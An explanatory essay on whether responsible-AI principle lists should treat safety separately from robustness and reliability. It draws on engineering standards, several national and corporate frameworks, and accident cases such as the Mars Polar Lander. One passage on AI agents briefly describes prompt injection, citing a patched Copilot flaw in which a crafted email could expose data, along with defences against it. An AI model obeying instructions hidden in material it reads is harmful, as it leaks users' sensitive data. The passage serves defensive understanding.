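# Should Safety Be a Separate Principle from Robustness and Reliability in Responsible AI?

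## What do reliability, robustness and safety mean?

Many lists of responsible AI principles published by companies, governments and professional bodies put safety under the same heading as robustness or reliability. Critics argue that preventing harm needs its own principle, because a system can do exactly what its builders intended, under every condition they planned for, and still hurt people.

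"Responsible AI" is a loose name for efforts to build and use artificial intelligence in ways a society can accept. A principle, which some organisations call a "pillar", is one named heading in a list of commitments to that goal. Privacy and fairness are common examples. A principle usually has no legal force, but an organisation may assign tests, review questions and staff to each one, so it can matter whether two topics share a heading or have their own.

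AI took words from reliability engineering and system safety, two fields much older than the lists of AI principles. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, traces reliability engineering to the growth of military electronics after the Second World War. System safety, the discipline of identifying and controlling hazards in a whole system, including its people and organisations, came out of the American ballistic missile programmes of the 1950s.

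### Specification

A specification is a statement of what a system is supposed to do. People usually write one down for a machine or a conventional program. For example, the specification for a sensor on an automatic gate might require it to report any car standing in the gateway within a tenth of a second, in daylight or darkness.

In machine learning there is often no such document. *Safety and Robustness*, a handbook entry by Hernandez-Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, points out that developers tend to convey the task through examples, rewards, or a loss function, which is the error score that training tries to reduce. For example, a developer who trains a model on labelled photographs of pedestrians has specified "pedestrian" without defining the word. The entry also notes that specifications leave out many things a system should not do. A loss function makes this gap worse, because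 such prohibitions often rest on common sense and are hard to express as a score.

### Reliability

Reliability is how consistently a system does what its specification requires, under stated conditions and over a stated time. Engineers turn this into a probability. In the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) is the probability of "performing as required" between two moments, t1 and t2, under given conditions. If the clock starts at zero, the expression shortens to R(t), the reliability function or survival function:

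R(t) = P(T > t)

Here T is the time of the first failure, so R(t) is the probability of no failure up to time t. When failures occur at a constant average rate λ, the formula becomes R(t) = e^(−λt).

Suppose the gate sensor fails on average once in 10,000 hours, so λ is 0.0001 per hour. The chance that it runs for 1,000 hours without failing is e^(−0.1), or about 0.905. Over a year (8,760 hours), the chance drops to about 0.42. The sensor is therefore more likely than not to fail within a year, even though it averages about fourteen months between failures.

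The number is meaningful only when its conditions are specified. Electropedia's list of conditions includes the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance. If the sensor is moved from a mild climate to a desert, the 0.905 no longer applies. Time can also be measured in units other than hours. A companion Electropedia entry on *reliability* allows operating cycles or distance travelled, and for a language model a sensible unit might be requests answered.

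The systems engineering reference SEBoK's *Reliability (glossary)* also says that the function "must be explicitly defined". Without that definition, nobody can count failures. This requirement is easy to meet for a gate sensor but harder for an AI model whose specification consists of examples. Two evaluators can disagree about whether the same output from such a model was a failure, and then they will also disagree about R(t).

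### Robustness

Robustness is how well a system keeps performing when its inputs, surroundings or components depart from normal, including when someone attacks it. In a standard on neural networks, the International Organization for Standardization and the IEC (ISO/IEC, 2023) connect robustness with a system's ability "to maintain its level of performance under varying conditions".

Robustness is always the robustness of something to something, such as a classifier's accuracy to blurred images or a robot's balance to a shove. An image classifier may keep nearly all its accuracy when the camera lens is dirty and lose most of it when an attacker alters a few pixels, so calling it simply "robust" or "not robust" is incomplete. Similarly, a draft for a later part of the same ISO/IEC standard defines the related term "stability" as the ability to produce invariant output under "specified perturbations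 on input", so a tester must first name the perturbations.

The line between robustness and reliability depends partly on the conditions a system is specified for. If a sensor's data sheet covers only clear weather, its performance in fog is a question of robustness, but the same performance counts towards reliability once the manufacturer adds fog to the stated conditions. It is therefore unsurprising that robustness is a sub-characteristic of reliability in the ISO/IEC quality model for AI systems, published in 2023.

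### Harm, hazard, risk and safety

The standard starting point for defining safety is a set of linked definitions in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), which engineers call Guide 51. ISO and IEC wrote it for committees that draft standards, so its wording appears across many industries. The 2014 edition is still current, and IEC's *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026) list it among the documents that their readers must apply.

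Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a "potential source of harm". System safety engineers generally use "hazard" more narrowly, for a state of the system that can lead to harm in some surroundings. For example, a heavy gate swinging shut with nothing to stop it is a hazard in this sense, but it injures someone only if they are in the gateway.

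Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the gate, these are how often people walk through, how often it closes at the wrong moment, and whether people can get out of the way. The definition does not specify how to weigh probability against severity, so ranking a gate that bruises a shin every month against one that kills someone once in a thousand years takes judgment as well as arithmetic.

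Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, so the more familiar phrase "freedom from unacceptable risk" means the same thing.

A safe system can still carry some risk. ISO/IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, so they prefer the term "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

The definition also includes a value judgement. Tolerable risk is whatever level people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) describes the same practice in safety science, where there is no universal threshold and the acceptable level changes with the industry and the application. Two engineers could therefore agree on every probability and every injury and still disagree about whether the gate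 is safe. Calculating R(t) doesn't require quite this kind of judgement, although someone must still decide how much reliability is enough.

Guide 51 also requires drafters of standards to consider uses that the supplier did not intend but could have predicted, such as children riding on the gate. A safety assessment must cover such uses, even though a reliability figure for "given conditions" can leave them out.

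There is less agreement about which harms count than about the rest. Fearnley and Habli say that safety traditionally covers harm to health, property and the environment, and argue that writers on AI have stretched the term well beyond this. European standards bodies are also changing the list in their draft standard of May 2026, which iTeh Standards lists as *AI Risk Management*. The draft keeps Guide 51's definition of risk and its core definition of hazard, but adds interference with fundamental rights to the definition of harm. It counts damage to property or the environment only where that damage can lead to an injury or to interference with fundamental rights. Under the draft, reading someone's personal data without consent would be a harm, even if the person lost nothing and never found out.

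### The dependable-computing taxonomy

Computer scientists had meanwhile been building a vocabulary of their own. In 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, set out what they hoped was a minimum consensus, after more than two decades of committee work. Their umbrella term is dependability, the ability to deliver a service that users can justifiably trust. Under it they list five attributes:

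- availability, or readiness for correct service
- reliability, or continuity of correct service
- safety, or the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment
- integrity, or the absence of improper alterations to the system
- maintainability, or the ability to undergo modifications and repairs

The main list thus has separate entries for reliability and safety but none for robustness. Avižienis and colleagues treat robustness as a secondary attribute, "dependability with respect to external faults", which ties it to a particular class of faults, as the phrase "robustness to something" suggests.

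The list is based on a model of how systems fail. A system's function is what people intend it to do, and a functional specification describes that function. Service is correct when it implements the function. A fault, such as a wrong instruction in a program, can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. It then produces an error, which is a bad internal state. If the error spreads far enough to alter the service that users receive, the system has failed. Reliability concerns how long a system runs before it fails.

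Safety in the taxonomy concerns the consequences for people and their surroundings, so a system can have either reliability or safety without the other. Many railway signals, for example, turn red when their circuit breaks. The signal has failed to deliver its service, but the trains stop and nobody is hurt. *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, a research report by Avižienis, Laprie and Randell that preceded the 2004 paper, calls a system "fail-safe" if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. Both works also warn that availability and safety may conflict. In the signal example, stopping the trains protects people but interrupts the service.

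One difference between the taxonomy and Guide 51 is the threshold. The taxonomy's "catastrophic consequences" suggests rare and terrible events, whereas Guide 51's "risk which is not tolerable" can also cover frequent minor injuries, such as those from a gate that bruises somebody every week.

The other difference goes deeper, and it shows in how the earlier report turns safety into a measure. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell put two kinds of condition together into one "safe state": correct service, and incorrect service after a failure that was not catastrophic. Safety is then the time until the system leaves that state, or in their phrase "reliability with respect to catastrophic failures". The formula has the same shape as before:

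S(t) = P(no catastrophic failure up to time t)

If one in a hundred of the gate sensor's failures is catastrophic, the catastrophic failure rate is 0.000001 per hour, compared with 0.0001 for all failures. S(1,000) is then about 0.999, compared with 0.905 for reliability. On this measure a system can never be less safe than it is reliable, because every catastrophic failure is also a failure. But this result depends on defining correct service as part of the safe state, so harm done by a system in correct service cannot lower S(t). Guide 51 does not make this assumption and counts a risk whether or not anything failed.

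One clause in the taxonomy narrows the gap. Avižienis and colleagues count a service as failed when it breaks its functional specification, and also when the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". A system that faithfully implements a bad specification can therefore still fail. How many harmful outcomes count as failures under this clause depends on how broadly one reads "what the system is intended to do".

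Recent software standards also separate the two properties. ISO/IEC added safety as a separate quality characteristic in the 2023 revision of its general quality model for software and computer products. arc42's *ISO 25059*, a web summary of the companion model for AI, defines safety as how well a product protects people, their surroundings and possessions, businesses and other software from harm "in a specified context of use". A new edition is due to replace the 2023 version of the AI model.

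### Specification against consequences

The definitions differ in detail but they share a pattern. Engineers judge reliability and robustness against a specification, and they judge safety against consequences.

Suppose the gate closes on a cyclist. The specification only requires the sensor to report cars, so an engineer recording the sensor's failures has nothing to enter unless the owner concedes that the specification was inadequate. An engineer assessing the gate's safety has to explain the injury whether or not the owner concedes this. If the sensor instead stops working overnight and the gate stays open until morning, the first engineer records a failure even though nobody was hurt.

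Engineers can write the prevention of harm into the specification. A rule that the gate must stop when it meets resistance is a safety constraint, which limits how a system may pursue its purpose in order to prevent a hazard. Once the rule is in the specification, breaking it counts as a failure like any other, and reliability engineers can measure how often it happens. But they cannot learn from the specification whether it contains the right constraints. Avižienis and colleagues accept that specifications, like any system, "are likely to contain faults". To find a missing constraint, someone has to consider what the gate could do to the people around it.

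This is also why a component can be reliable by itself, while safety depends on the whole system and its surroundings. A technician can put the sensor on a bench, reproduce the stated conditions and estimate R(t) without knowing where the sensor will be used. Reliability figures for parts also combine into a figure for the whole. If ten parts as reliable as the sensor must all work, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten last 1,000 hours is 0.905¹⁰, or about 0.37.

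Safety figures can't be combined in the same way, because a sensor on a bench has none. A missed detection scratches some paint if the sensor is fitted to a light plastic barrier, but the same sensor, with the same R(t), could be part of a fatal accident on a two-tonne steel gate. The IEC's Electropedia reflects this outward focus by defining *safety* as "freedom from unacceptable risk to the outside". Leveson calls safety an emergent property of systems for the same reason. Even in commercial aviation, where engineers set reliability targets for each component to make aircraft safe, Leveson says they start from the hazards and trace these down to the parts.

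The system also includes the place where the machine is used and the people around it. The steel gate may be acceptably safe at a depot where trained drivers pass twice a day, but the same gate, with every part just as reliable, may not be acceptably safe outside a primary school.

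## How do existing lists of AI principles group the three?

The gate outside the primary school is a test for any list of AI principles. Suppose the sensor meets its specification in all weathers and the gate still injures a child. A list passes if the gate violates something in it even though nothing malfunctioned. A list can pass even if safety shares a heading with robustness or reliability, and can fail even if safety has its own, so the wording under each heading matters as well as the grouping.

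Seven well-known lists show the main ways of grouping safety, robustness and reliability. None is binding law, and all are broader than the lists that armed forces publish for their own systems.

Three of the seven lists group safety with robustness or reliability. The *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), has a principle of "robustness, security and safety". The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group drew up, include a requirement of "technical robustness and safety". Microsoft's *Principles and approach* has "reliability and safety" as one of its six principles.

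The other four lists separate the properties at least partly. The first two are the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Canadian government's 2023 voluntary code for advanced generative AI. The third is AI Verify, a testing framework that began as a Singapore government project. The fourth is *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the German research organisation Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue for developers and auditors.

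| List | Relevant headings | What the text requires on safety | Does it count against a system that works as intended and does harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, revised 2024 | Robustness, security and safety | No unreasonable safety or security risk, in normal use as well as misuse | Yes, if the risk is unreasonable |
| European Commission expert group | Technical robustness and safety | Reliable behaviour, as little unintentional harm as possible, and no unacceptable harm | Yes, and a higher principle of preventing harm also applies |
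| Microsoft | Reliability and safety | Systems that "perform reliably and safely" | Unclear, because the entry does not mention harm |
| NIST | Safe; valid and reliable (includes robustness) | No danger to life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions | Yes, for those kinds of harm |
| AI Verify | Safety; robustness; reproducibility | No harm to people, especially physical harm, and measures to reduce it | Yes |
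| Canada's code | Safety; validity and robustness | Assessment and reduction of foreseeable adverse impacts before release | Yes |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Reliability (includes robustness); safety and security | Functional safety, among other things | Depends on how broadly the assessor reads "functional safety" |

### Joined headings

The OECD's wording passes the test. Under its *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, systems should "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety and/or security risks". A system must meet both conditions, so a gate that functions appropriately but poses an unreasonable safety risk falls short. The principle applies in "conditions of normal use" as well as in misuse and other adverse conditions, so nobody has to show that the surroundings were unusual.

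"Unreasonable" doesn't specify how much risk is too much, much like "tolerable" in Guide 51. The OECD says that consumer protection law and similar rules already identify unreasonable safety risks, and that governments must decide how far those rules apply to AI.

The OECD revised the recommendation in May 2024, and 47 jurisdictions now endorse it, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The revision made the concern with harm more explicit. Under the revised text, people should be able to override a system, repair it or take it out of service safely if it risks "undue harm" or shows undesired behaviour. A system that behaves as its designers wanted can therefore still qualify for shutdown if it risks undue harm.

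In the same revision, the OECD moved its text on risk management to the accountability principle and added a call for safeguards against intentional misuse to its principle on human rights. A reader who looks only under the heading with "safety" in it will miss these related duties. The OECD does say that its principles are complementary and that readers should consider them as a whole.

The European expert group's guidelines begin with four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The guidelines then turn these principles into seven practical requirements, one of which is "technical robustness and safety". PANELFIT's *Technical robustness and safety*, guidance from a European project on research ethics and data protection, quotes the group's statement that technical robustness is "closely linked to the principle of prevention of harm".

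The group joined safety to robustness at the practical level but listed the prevention of harm as a separate principle at a higher level. An advocate of a separate safety principle could therefore cite the guidelines in support.

The requirement itself also passes the test. Developers must make systems "reliably behave as intended", but they must also prevent unacceptable harm and protect people's physical and mental integrity. The emphasis shifts in the more detailed text, where the group divides the requirement into four parts:

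- resilience to attack and security
- a fallback plan and general safety
- accuracy
- reliability and reproducibility

Three of the four parts are mostly about performance or protection from attackers, and the fourth covers both general safety and the fallback plan. An organisation that builds its checklist from the four parts, without the principle they belong to, could easily spend most of its effort on performance.

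Microsoft's current entry is much shorter. It has the sentence "AI systems should perform reliably and safely", followed by a question about how a system might function well across different conditions and contexts, including ones its designers did not intend. That is close to a definition of robustness. "Safely" could cover the injured child, but the entry does not explain the word.

An earlier document, the second version of the company's Responsible AI Standard (Microsoft, 2022), shows more fully how a company can put such a principle into practice. It set three goals for reliability and safety. For the first, a team had to document how it defined "reliable and safe behavior" and what error rates it would accept. The team then had to list the operating factors that mattered, such as input quality, set an acceptable range for each, and test the system within those ranges.

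The second goal covered "predictable failures", including false positives and false negatives. Teams had to describe how each failure would affect people, then either change the design to prevent it or prepare a fallback. The third goal required teams to monitor their systems after release. If a team learned that its system was unfit for an intended use, it had to fix the problem, withdraw that use or discontinue the system.

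This process covers harm to people mainly when it results from a failure. The gate's sensor ignores the cyclist as specified, so this is not a false negative, and the team has nothing to analyse under the second goal. The standard left the definition of "safe behavior" to the team. A careful team could have made it broad enough to include the cyclist, and the standard recommended interviewing safety experts where people's safety was at stake.

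Microsoft's 2022 standard addressed harm from working systems under its accountability principle, which required an early assessment of each system's impact on people, organisations and society. The standard as a whole was therefore better at catching harmful but working systems than its reliability and safety goals alone.

Those goals are no longer the current rules. Microsoft's 2026 *Responsible AI Transparency Report* keeps the six principles but describes a comprehensive redesign of the standard. The new version has separate chapters for developers and deployers, and adds safeguards for uses with higher potential risk.

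Research papers vary just as much. *Socially Responsible AI Algorithms* (2021) gives safety its own heading, but the four objectives under it are accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, with accuracy as the "fundamental component". A model could score well on all four and still hurt the people who use it. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) has a joint heading, "Safety and Reliability", but defines the two words separately. It defines safety as minimising the risk of harm, including psychological and social harm such as confusion, mental overload and misinformation, and reliability as consistent and predictable performance. It therefore gives harm more attention than the 2021 paper does, despite grouping safety with reliability.

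### Separate headings

Canada's code separates safety from robustness especially clearly. Under "safety", companies agree to assess the adverse impacts they can reasonably foresee, including those from inappropriate or malicious use, and to take proportionate measures against them. The requirement that systems operate as intended is under a separate heading, "validity and robustness". A company that shows its model works as intended has therefore not yet shown that it meets the safety commitments.

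NIST defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. Under this definition, as under Guide 51's, a system can be unsafe even if nothing has failed. NIST places robustness under "valid and reliable", which it treats as a base for the other characteristics. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) summarises NIST's idea of reliability as emphasising robustness, reproducibility and resistance to degradation. It also gives reliability its own pillar and says that a reliable system should deliver value "without compromising safety or ethics", a condition that would be unnecessary if reliability guaranteed safety.

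NIST only partly separates safety from robustness, however. The heading that covers robustness is mostly about performance, but it also includes a requirement that systems minimise potential harm to people in unexpected settings.

AI Verify divides the terms further. Safety, security and robustness are three of its eleven principles, and a system's ability to perform its functions consistently comes under a fourth, "reproducibility". The original toolkit included technical tests for robustness, but for safety it relied on process checks, in which a company documents steps such as its risk assessment. Making safety a separate principle therefore ensures that someone asks about it, but does not provide a way to measure it.

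The Fraunhofer catalogue instead groups robustness under reliability, along with performance in standard cases, the interception of errors and the estimation of uncertainty. Safety shares a dimension with security, and the first risk area in that dimension is functional safety. Engineers generally use that term for the part of safety that depends on a control system responding correctly to its inputs. On this narrow reading, an assessor looks for hazards that arise when the system malfunctions and may miss the gate that follows a bad specification, which a broader reading would include.

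An example from the same catalogue shows why the headings overlap in practice. Poretschkin and colleagues describe an autonomous vehicle that fails to detect pedestrians because of noise in the image. An assessor could reasonably record this failure as both poor robustness and a danger to people.

The framework in *Are You Worthy of My Trust?* (Dacon, 2023) has separate dimensions for "Safety & Security" and "Robustness & Reliability", and places both, together with privacy, under a root principle of "Harm Prevention". Dacon says that the dimensions are not mutually exclusive. The safety dimension calls for performance as intended "without harming humans or the environment", while the robustness dimension is aimed at consistent outputs, partly because these reduce harm. As in the European guidelines, robustness is one means of preventing harm.

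### Reasons for joining and separating

The usual reason for grouping the properties is that they depend on one another. The OECD calls them "interlinked" and gives the example of connected cars and home appliances, which poor digital security can make dangerous. The example supports considering security and safety together, but it covers only harm that starts with a weakness in the product, not harm from the ordinary operation of a secure appliance.

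*Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) gives a more explicit argument for grouping safety with robustness. It connects both with non-maleficence, the duty not to cause harm, which AI ethics took from medical ethics. It defines safety as the avoidance of harm and robustness as the ability to remain safe and accurate under adverse conditions. A system that becomes dangerous when it is attacked or its surroundings change is not safe. Safety therefore requires robustness, so the catalog puts the two under one set of requirements.

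This shows that an assessment of safety should include robustness, but not that robustness is enough. Corrêa and Mönig don't say that it is. They are concerned with "side effects" as well as vulnerabilities, and give the example of a recommendation system that produces addictive behaviour. Such a system may perform its intended task very well, so a system that works can still fall short of their definition of safety.

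Corrêa and Mönig's safety section is also narrower, dealing mainly with unintended harm, or accidents. They set aside malicious uses of AI because, they argue, these call for a single requirement, "prohibition and termination". A separate overarching principle, "No Harm", covers physical and societal risks.

The difficulty appears in the four levels of risk, because each level depends on what could happen through "failure or malfunctioning". A recommendation system can be addictive without malfunctioning, so an assessor has no obvious way to rate that harm under these criteria. The highest level, "unacceptable", has automated cyberattacks among its examples. They are sensible examples, but they don't fit the criterion because they do their damage when they succeed.

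Work on AI agents, which are language models that plan and use tools over many steps, suggests a more practical reason for grouping safety with robustness. In *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) treat "Safety and Robustness" as one core dimension of trustworthiness. They chose this dimension because it is critical in high-risk uses, which doesn't explain why the two properties share a heading. However, some of the attacks they describe threaten both properties and call for the same defences. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Qi and colleagues cite a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, since patched, through which a specially written email could expose sensitive data without any action by the user. Being misled by the email is a lack of robustness, and the exposure of the data is the harm.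 Filters on incoming text, limits on an agent's permissions and isolated environments for its tools can help with both.

If two problems share defences, an engineering team has good reason to handle them together, but less reason to evaluate them with a single question. Permission limits may stop an attacker from misusing an agent, for example, but the actions the agent is allowed to take may still be harmful.

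A common argument for separate headings is that a combined score would hide poor performance on one characteristic. NIST argues that the characteristics of trustworthy AI involve trade-offs, and that a system can do well on one and badly on another, for example by being secure but unfair. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) adds that Leveson's point about components and whole systems also applies to AI models.

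A list can also include security but omit safety. *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?* (Inie, 2024) cites a framework by Baldassarre and colleagues that names explainability, fairness, security and privacy as key components of trustworthy AI. Two of the invented products in Inie's survey illustrate the difference between security and safety. A self-driving truck that carries goods and a driverless bus that carries passengers overnight could be equally secure against hackers but expose different people to danger.

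### How practitioners read a joined heading

*AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) gives some evidence of how a joined heading can affect practice. It reports interviews with 21 scientists and engineers who worked with AI at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Before the interview, each person received a summary of the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles, one of which is "reliability and safety". The interviewers then asked which three or four principles mattered most in their work and how they dealt with those principles.

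The principle of reliability and safety came up in 19 of the 21 interviews, more than any other, but participants mostly discussed reliability. They interpreted the principle as meaning that a system should produce accurate and reproducible recommendations. They talked about collecting enough training data, differences between that data and real conditions, and recalibrating old models.

The heading may not be the only cause. The summary that participants received described the principle in one sentence, which said that systems should "reliably operate in the context of their intended purpose" throughout their lifecycle and did not mention harm. Participants who talked about accuracy may just have been following that text.

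This explanation doesn't fully account for another result from the same study. The summary of "transparency and explainability" did describe both halves: people should know when an AI system significantly affects them, and they should be able to find out what the system is doing and why. Participants still often treated the two terms as interchangeable, and often took them to mean only explainability. Evidently, readers can overlook one half of a joined heading even when the text defines both.

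The study provides only limited evidence about grouping. All the participants worked for one organisation, and they joined through calls for volunteers and recommendations from colleagues. Sanderson and colleagues did not give another group the same principles under separate headings, so nobody knows whether separate headings would have led participants to say more about harm.

Some participants considered harm even without a separate heading for it. One warned that software bugs could lead to "dangerous decisions downstream" and considered it essential that systems fail safely. Another said that a system's data, application and use all had to be safe. A third worried about a drone that keeps following its target after the remote pilot has flicked the switch to disable it. The first and third concerns begin with a fault inside the system.

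Two participants raised concerns about systems that work as intended, citing facial recognition and technologies with both civilian and military uses. The researchers placed these comments under a separate principle, that of human, social and environmental well-being. One participant said everybody has a "comfort line" about such work, and called it "a completely different topic" from privacy, fairness and the other issues in the principles.

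## Why is a reliable system not necessarily a safe one?

The Australian participants who brought up facial recognition were worried about a technology that works. System safety engineers have a general argument for taking such worries seriously, which Leveson (2011) sums up in *Engineering a Safer World*: high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

The argument makes two claims. One is that high reliability is not sufficient for safety:

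1. A system is reliable if it consistently does what its specification requires.
2. A specification can overlook a way of causing harm, or even require the behaviour that causes it.
3. Therefore, a system can be highly reliable and still be unsafe.

The other is that high reliability is not necessary for safety:

1. A system is safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm.
2. Some failures do no harm, and designers can make others harmless.
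3. Therefore, a system can fail often and still be safe.

Both claims are about what is possible, so one real example establishes each. Both are consistent with reliability usually improving safety. A car whose brakes fail less often is normally safer, and Leveson accepts that preventing part failures worked well for the simpler electromechanical systems of the past.

Leveson defines an accident as an unplanned and unacceptable loss, whether of life, equipment, money or a scientific mission. Some of the examples are therefore accidents in which nobody was hurt.

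### Reliable but unsafe

Leveson uses the example of a gun to show how much safety depends on the surroundings. If someone fires a gun in the middle of an empty desert, pointing it away from themselves, the gun is both reliable and safe. If the same person fires it the same way in a crowded shopping mall, the gun is just as reliable, but firing it is no longer safe.

A gun's reliability figures also hold only for given conditions, but these are the conditions that affect whether it fires, such as temperature, ammunition and cleaning. A mall has bystanders that a desert doesn't, but they don't affect whether the gun fires, so a tester has no reason to list them.

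In Leveson's example, a chemical plant makes its chemicals very reliably while releasing toxic material into the surrounding area, perhaps continually. This is a better example than a gun, which is designed to do damage. The plant is unsafe even though it is reliable as a whole, so reliability can fall short of safety even when engineers look beyond individual parts to the whole system.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) point out in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that employees can also reliably meet an organisation's other goals while compromising safety. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a launch needed for the International Space Station. Staff who met that deadline would have been reliable by that measure, even if they had compromised safety to do so.

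The Mars Polar Lander is a more complicated case. This NASA spacecraft reached Mars in December 1999 and was never heard from again. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown or the lander might tip over, so the software shut them down as soon as it registered a landing. The most likely sequence of events is as follows:

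1. The legs unfolded while the lander was still hanging from its parachute. This movement made at least one sensor give a brief false signal of touchdown.
2. The software accepted any signal that lasted for two consecutive readings. In ground tests, most of the false signals lasted that long.
3. The software stored the false signal instead of discarding it.
4. At a height of 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals. It used the stored one and shut down the engines.

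The lander was then descending at about 13 metres per second. Gravity on Mars is about 3.7 metres per second squared, so after a free fall of 40 metres the speed at impact would be:

√(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres per second

The planned landing speed was 2.4 metres per second. The lander sent no data during its descent, so nobody could confirm this account. A review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, had little doubt about the account. However, JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) also lists other plausible causes.

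In Leveson's view, no component failed. The noise from the legs was normal, and the software responded to it as required. Leveson calls this a "component interaction accident", in which each part meets its requirements but the parts together produce a disaster. More reliable parts would not have helped, because a lander with perfectly reliable legs, sensors and software built to the same requirements would have crashed on every landing.

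JPL's board blamed the software more. It found that engineers had meant the software to ignore early signals, but that this function "was not properly implemented". Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* gives details that help reconcile the two accounts. There was a general requirement for the software to guard against premature touchdown signals, but the software requirements did not specifically describe the false signals from the unfolding legs, so the designers did not allow for them.

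The software met its detailed requirements but broke the general one, so whether it was reliable depends on which of these counts as its specification. The chemical plant is better evidence that reliability is not sufficient for safety, because that example does not depend on such a choice.

The lander also shows that asking about harm is not enough by itself. Before the landing, a team of more than 50 senior experts had identified a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause of failure. According to JPL, the experts had no concerns after the contractor described the software and its testing.

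Adding a backup computer is a standard way to improve reliability. It protects against random breakdowns, because two computers are unlikely to break at the same moment, but not against a bad design that both share. The first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket, in 1996, failed for this reason. The main and backup computers in its guidance system both ran software from the older Ariane 4, and both received the same unexpected input. As Leveson explains, they shut themselves down "exactly as they were designed to do". The rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence.

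### Unreliable but safe

A railway signal that turns red when its circuit breaks fails safely. Leveson adds examples involving people. An operator who ignores the official procedure is unreliable by definition, but may prevent an accident if the procedure is dangerous in the circumstances. The reverse happened in 1979 at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, where operators contributed to a serious accident by following the instructions from their training.

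This doesn't mean operators should improvise, because departing from procedures has also caused accidents. Leveson notes that managers tend to praise or punish such departures depending on how they turn out.

Johnson and Holloway, in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering*, describe a case that began with a clear technical failure. In 2002, a Boeing 717 lost its right engine a few minutes after take-off from Launceston in Australia. The engine's electronic controller had two channels so that one could take over if the other failed, but both had failed. The crew landed safely on the remaining engine. About three weeks later, the same aircraft's left engine lost power, and again the crew landed without injury.

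Johnson and Holloway suggest that one can see the Launceston incident as a success, because redundancy prevented any loss of life. That is fair, but investigators found cracked solder joints in the controllers of both engines. If both controllers had failed on the same flight, neither engine could have backed up the other.

A good outcome can therefore be misleading. In June 1972, the cargo door of a DC-10 airliner opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario. Part of the cabin floor gave way, along with the control cables that ran through it. By coincidence, the pilot had practised controlling the plane with only its engines, and everyone survived. Leveson reports that the manufacturer blamed the baggage handler and did not change the basic design. In March 1974, the cargo door of a fully loaded DC-10 opened near Paris, and 346 people died.

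No one died when the aircraft failed on the Windsor flight, but this does not show that an unreliable aircraft can be safe, because the passengers survived through skill and luck, not through anything the manufacturer had arranged. The railway signal is a good example of a system that can be unreliable but safe, because engineers have designed it so that a failure will do no harm.

### When more reliability means more harm

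Reliability and safety can also conflict. Leveson gives the example of a tank of pressurised gas. Stronger walls make the tank burst less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, so the explosion can do more damage.

Suppose a thin-walled tank bursts once in 100 years on average and injures one person each time. A thick-walled tank bursts once in 1,000 years but injures 20 people. The thick-walled tank is ten times as reliable, yet it injures twice as many people a year on average (0.02 compared with 0.01).

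Extra strength increases the average harm only when it increases the damage from each explosion by a larger factor than it reduces the frequency of explosions. If the rarer explosion injured only five people, for example, the average would fall to 0.005 injuries a year and the thicker walls would be safer. Leveson's example therefore shows that reliability and safety can conflict, but not that they usually do.

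*Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook from Carnegie Mellon University, adds a relief valve to the example. The valve lets gas out before the pressure becomes dangerous, so a tank with thinner, less reliable walls can still be the safer one. However, the tank no longer stores the gas that the valve releases.

According to the textbook, a machine learning team that concentrates on making a model's mistakes rarer may neglect the equivalent of the valve, a mechanism that keeps a mistake from hurting anyone. The textbook recommends treating every machine-learned model as an unreliable component and designing the rest of the system accordingly.

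### The two claims applied to AI

In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology gives one AI example for each of Leveson's claims.

Facial recognition is an example of why reliability is not sufficient for safety. These systems are becoming more accurate and reliable, and people with malicious intent can use them to marginalise individuals or groups. The harm comes from correct matches, so better accuracy would make the systems more effective at finding the people their users want to exclude.

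The people being tracked are in the same danger even if this is misuse and the users are at fault. It is also not always misuse from the operator's point of view, since an authority that buys the system to track a minority is using it for the purpose it paid for.

AI weather forecasting for aviation illustrates why reliability is not necessary for safety. A wrong forecast may cost money, but it is usually acceptable because crews can correct it with real-time measurements and pilots train for sudden changes in the weather. Dobbe adds that this holds only if the wider system is properly designed to keep unreliable outputs from leading to hazards.

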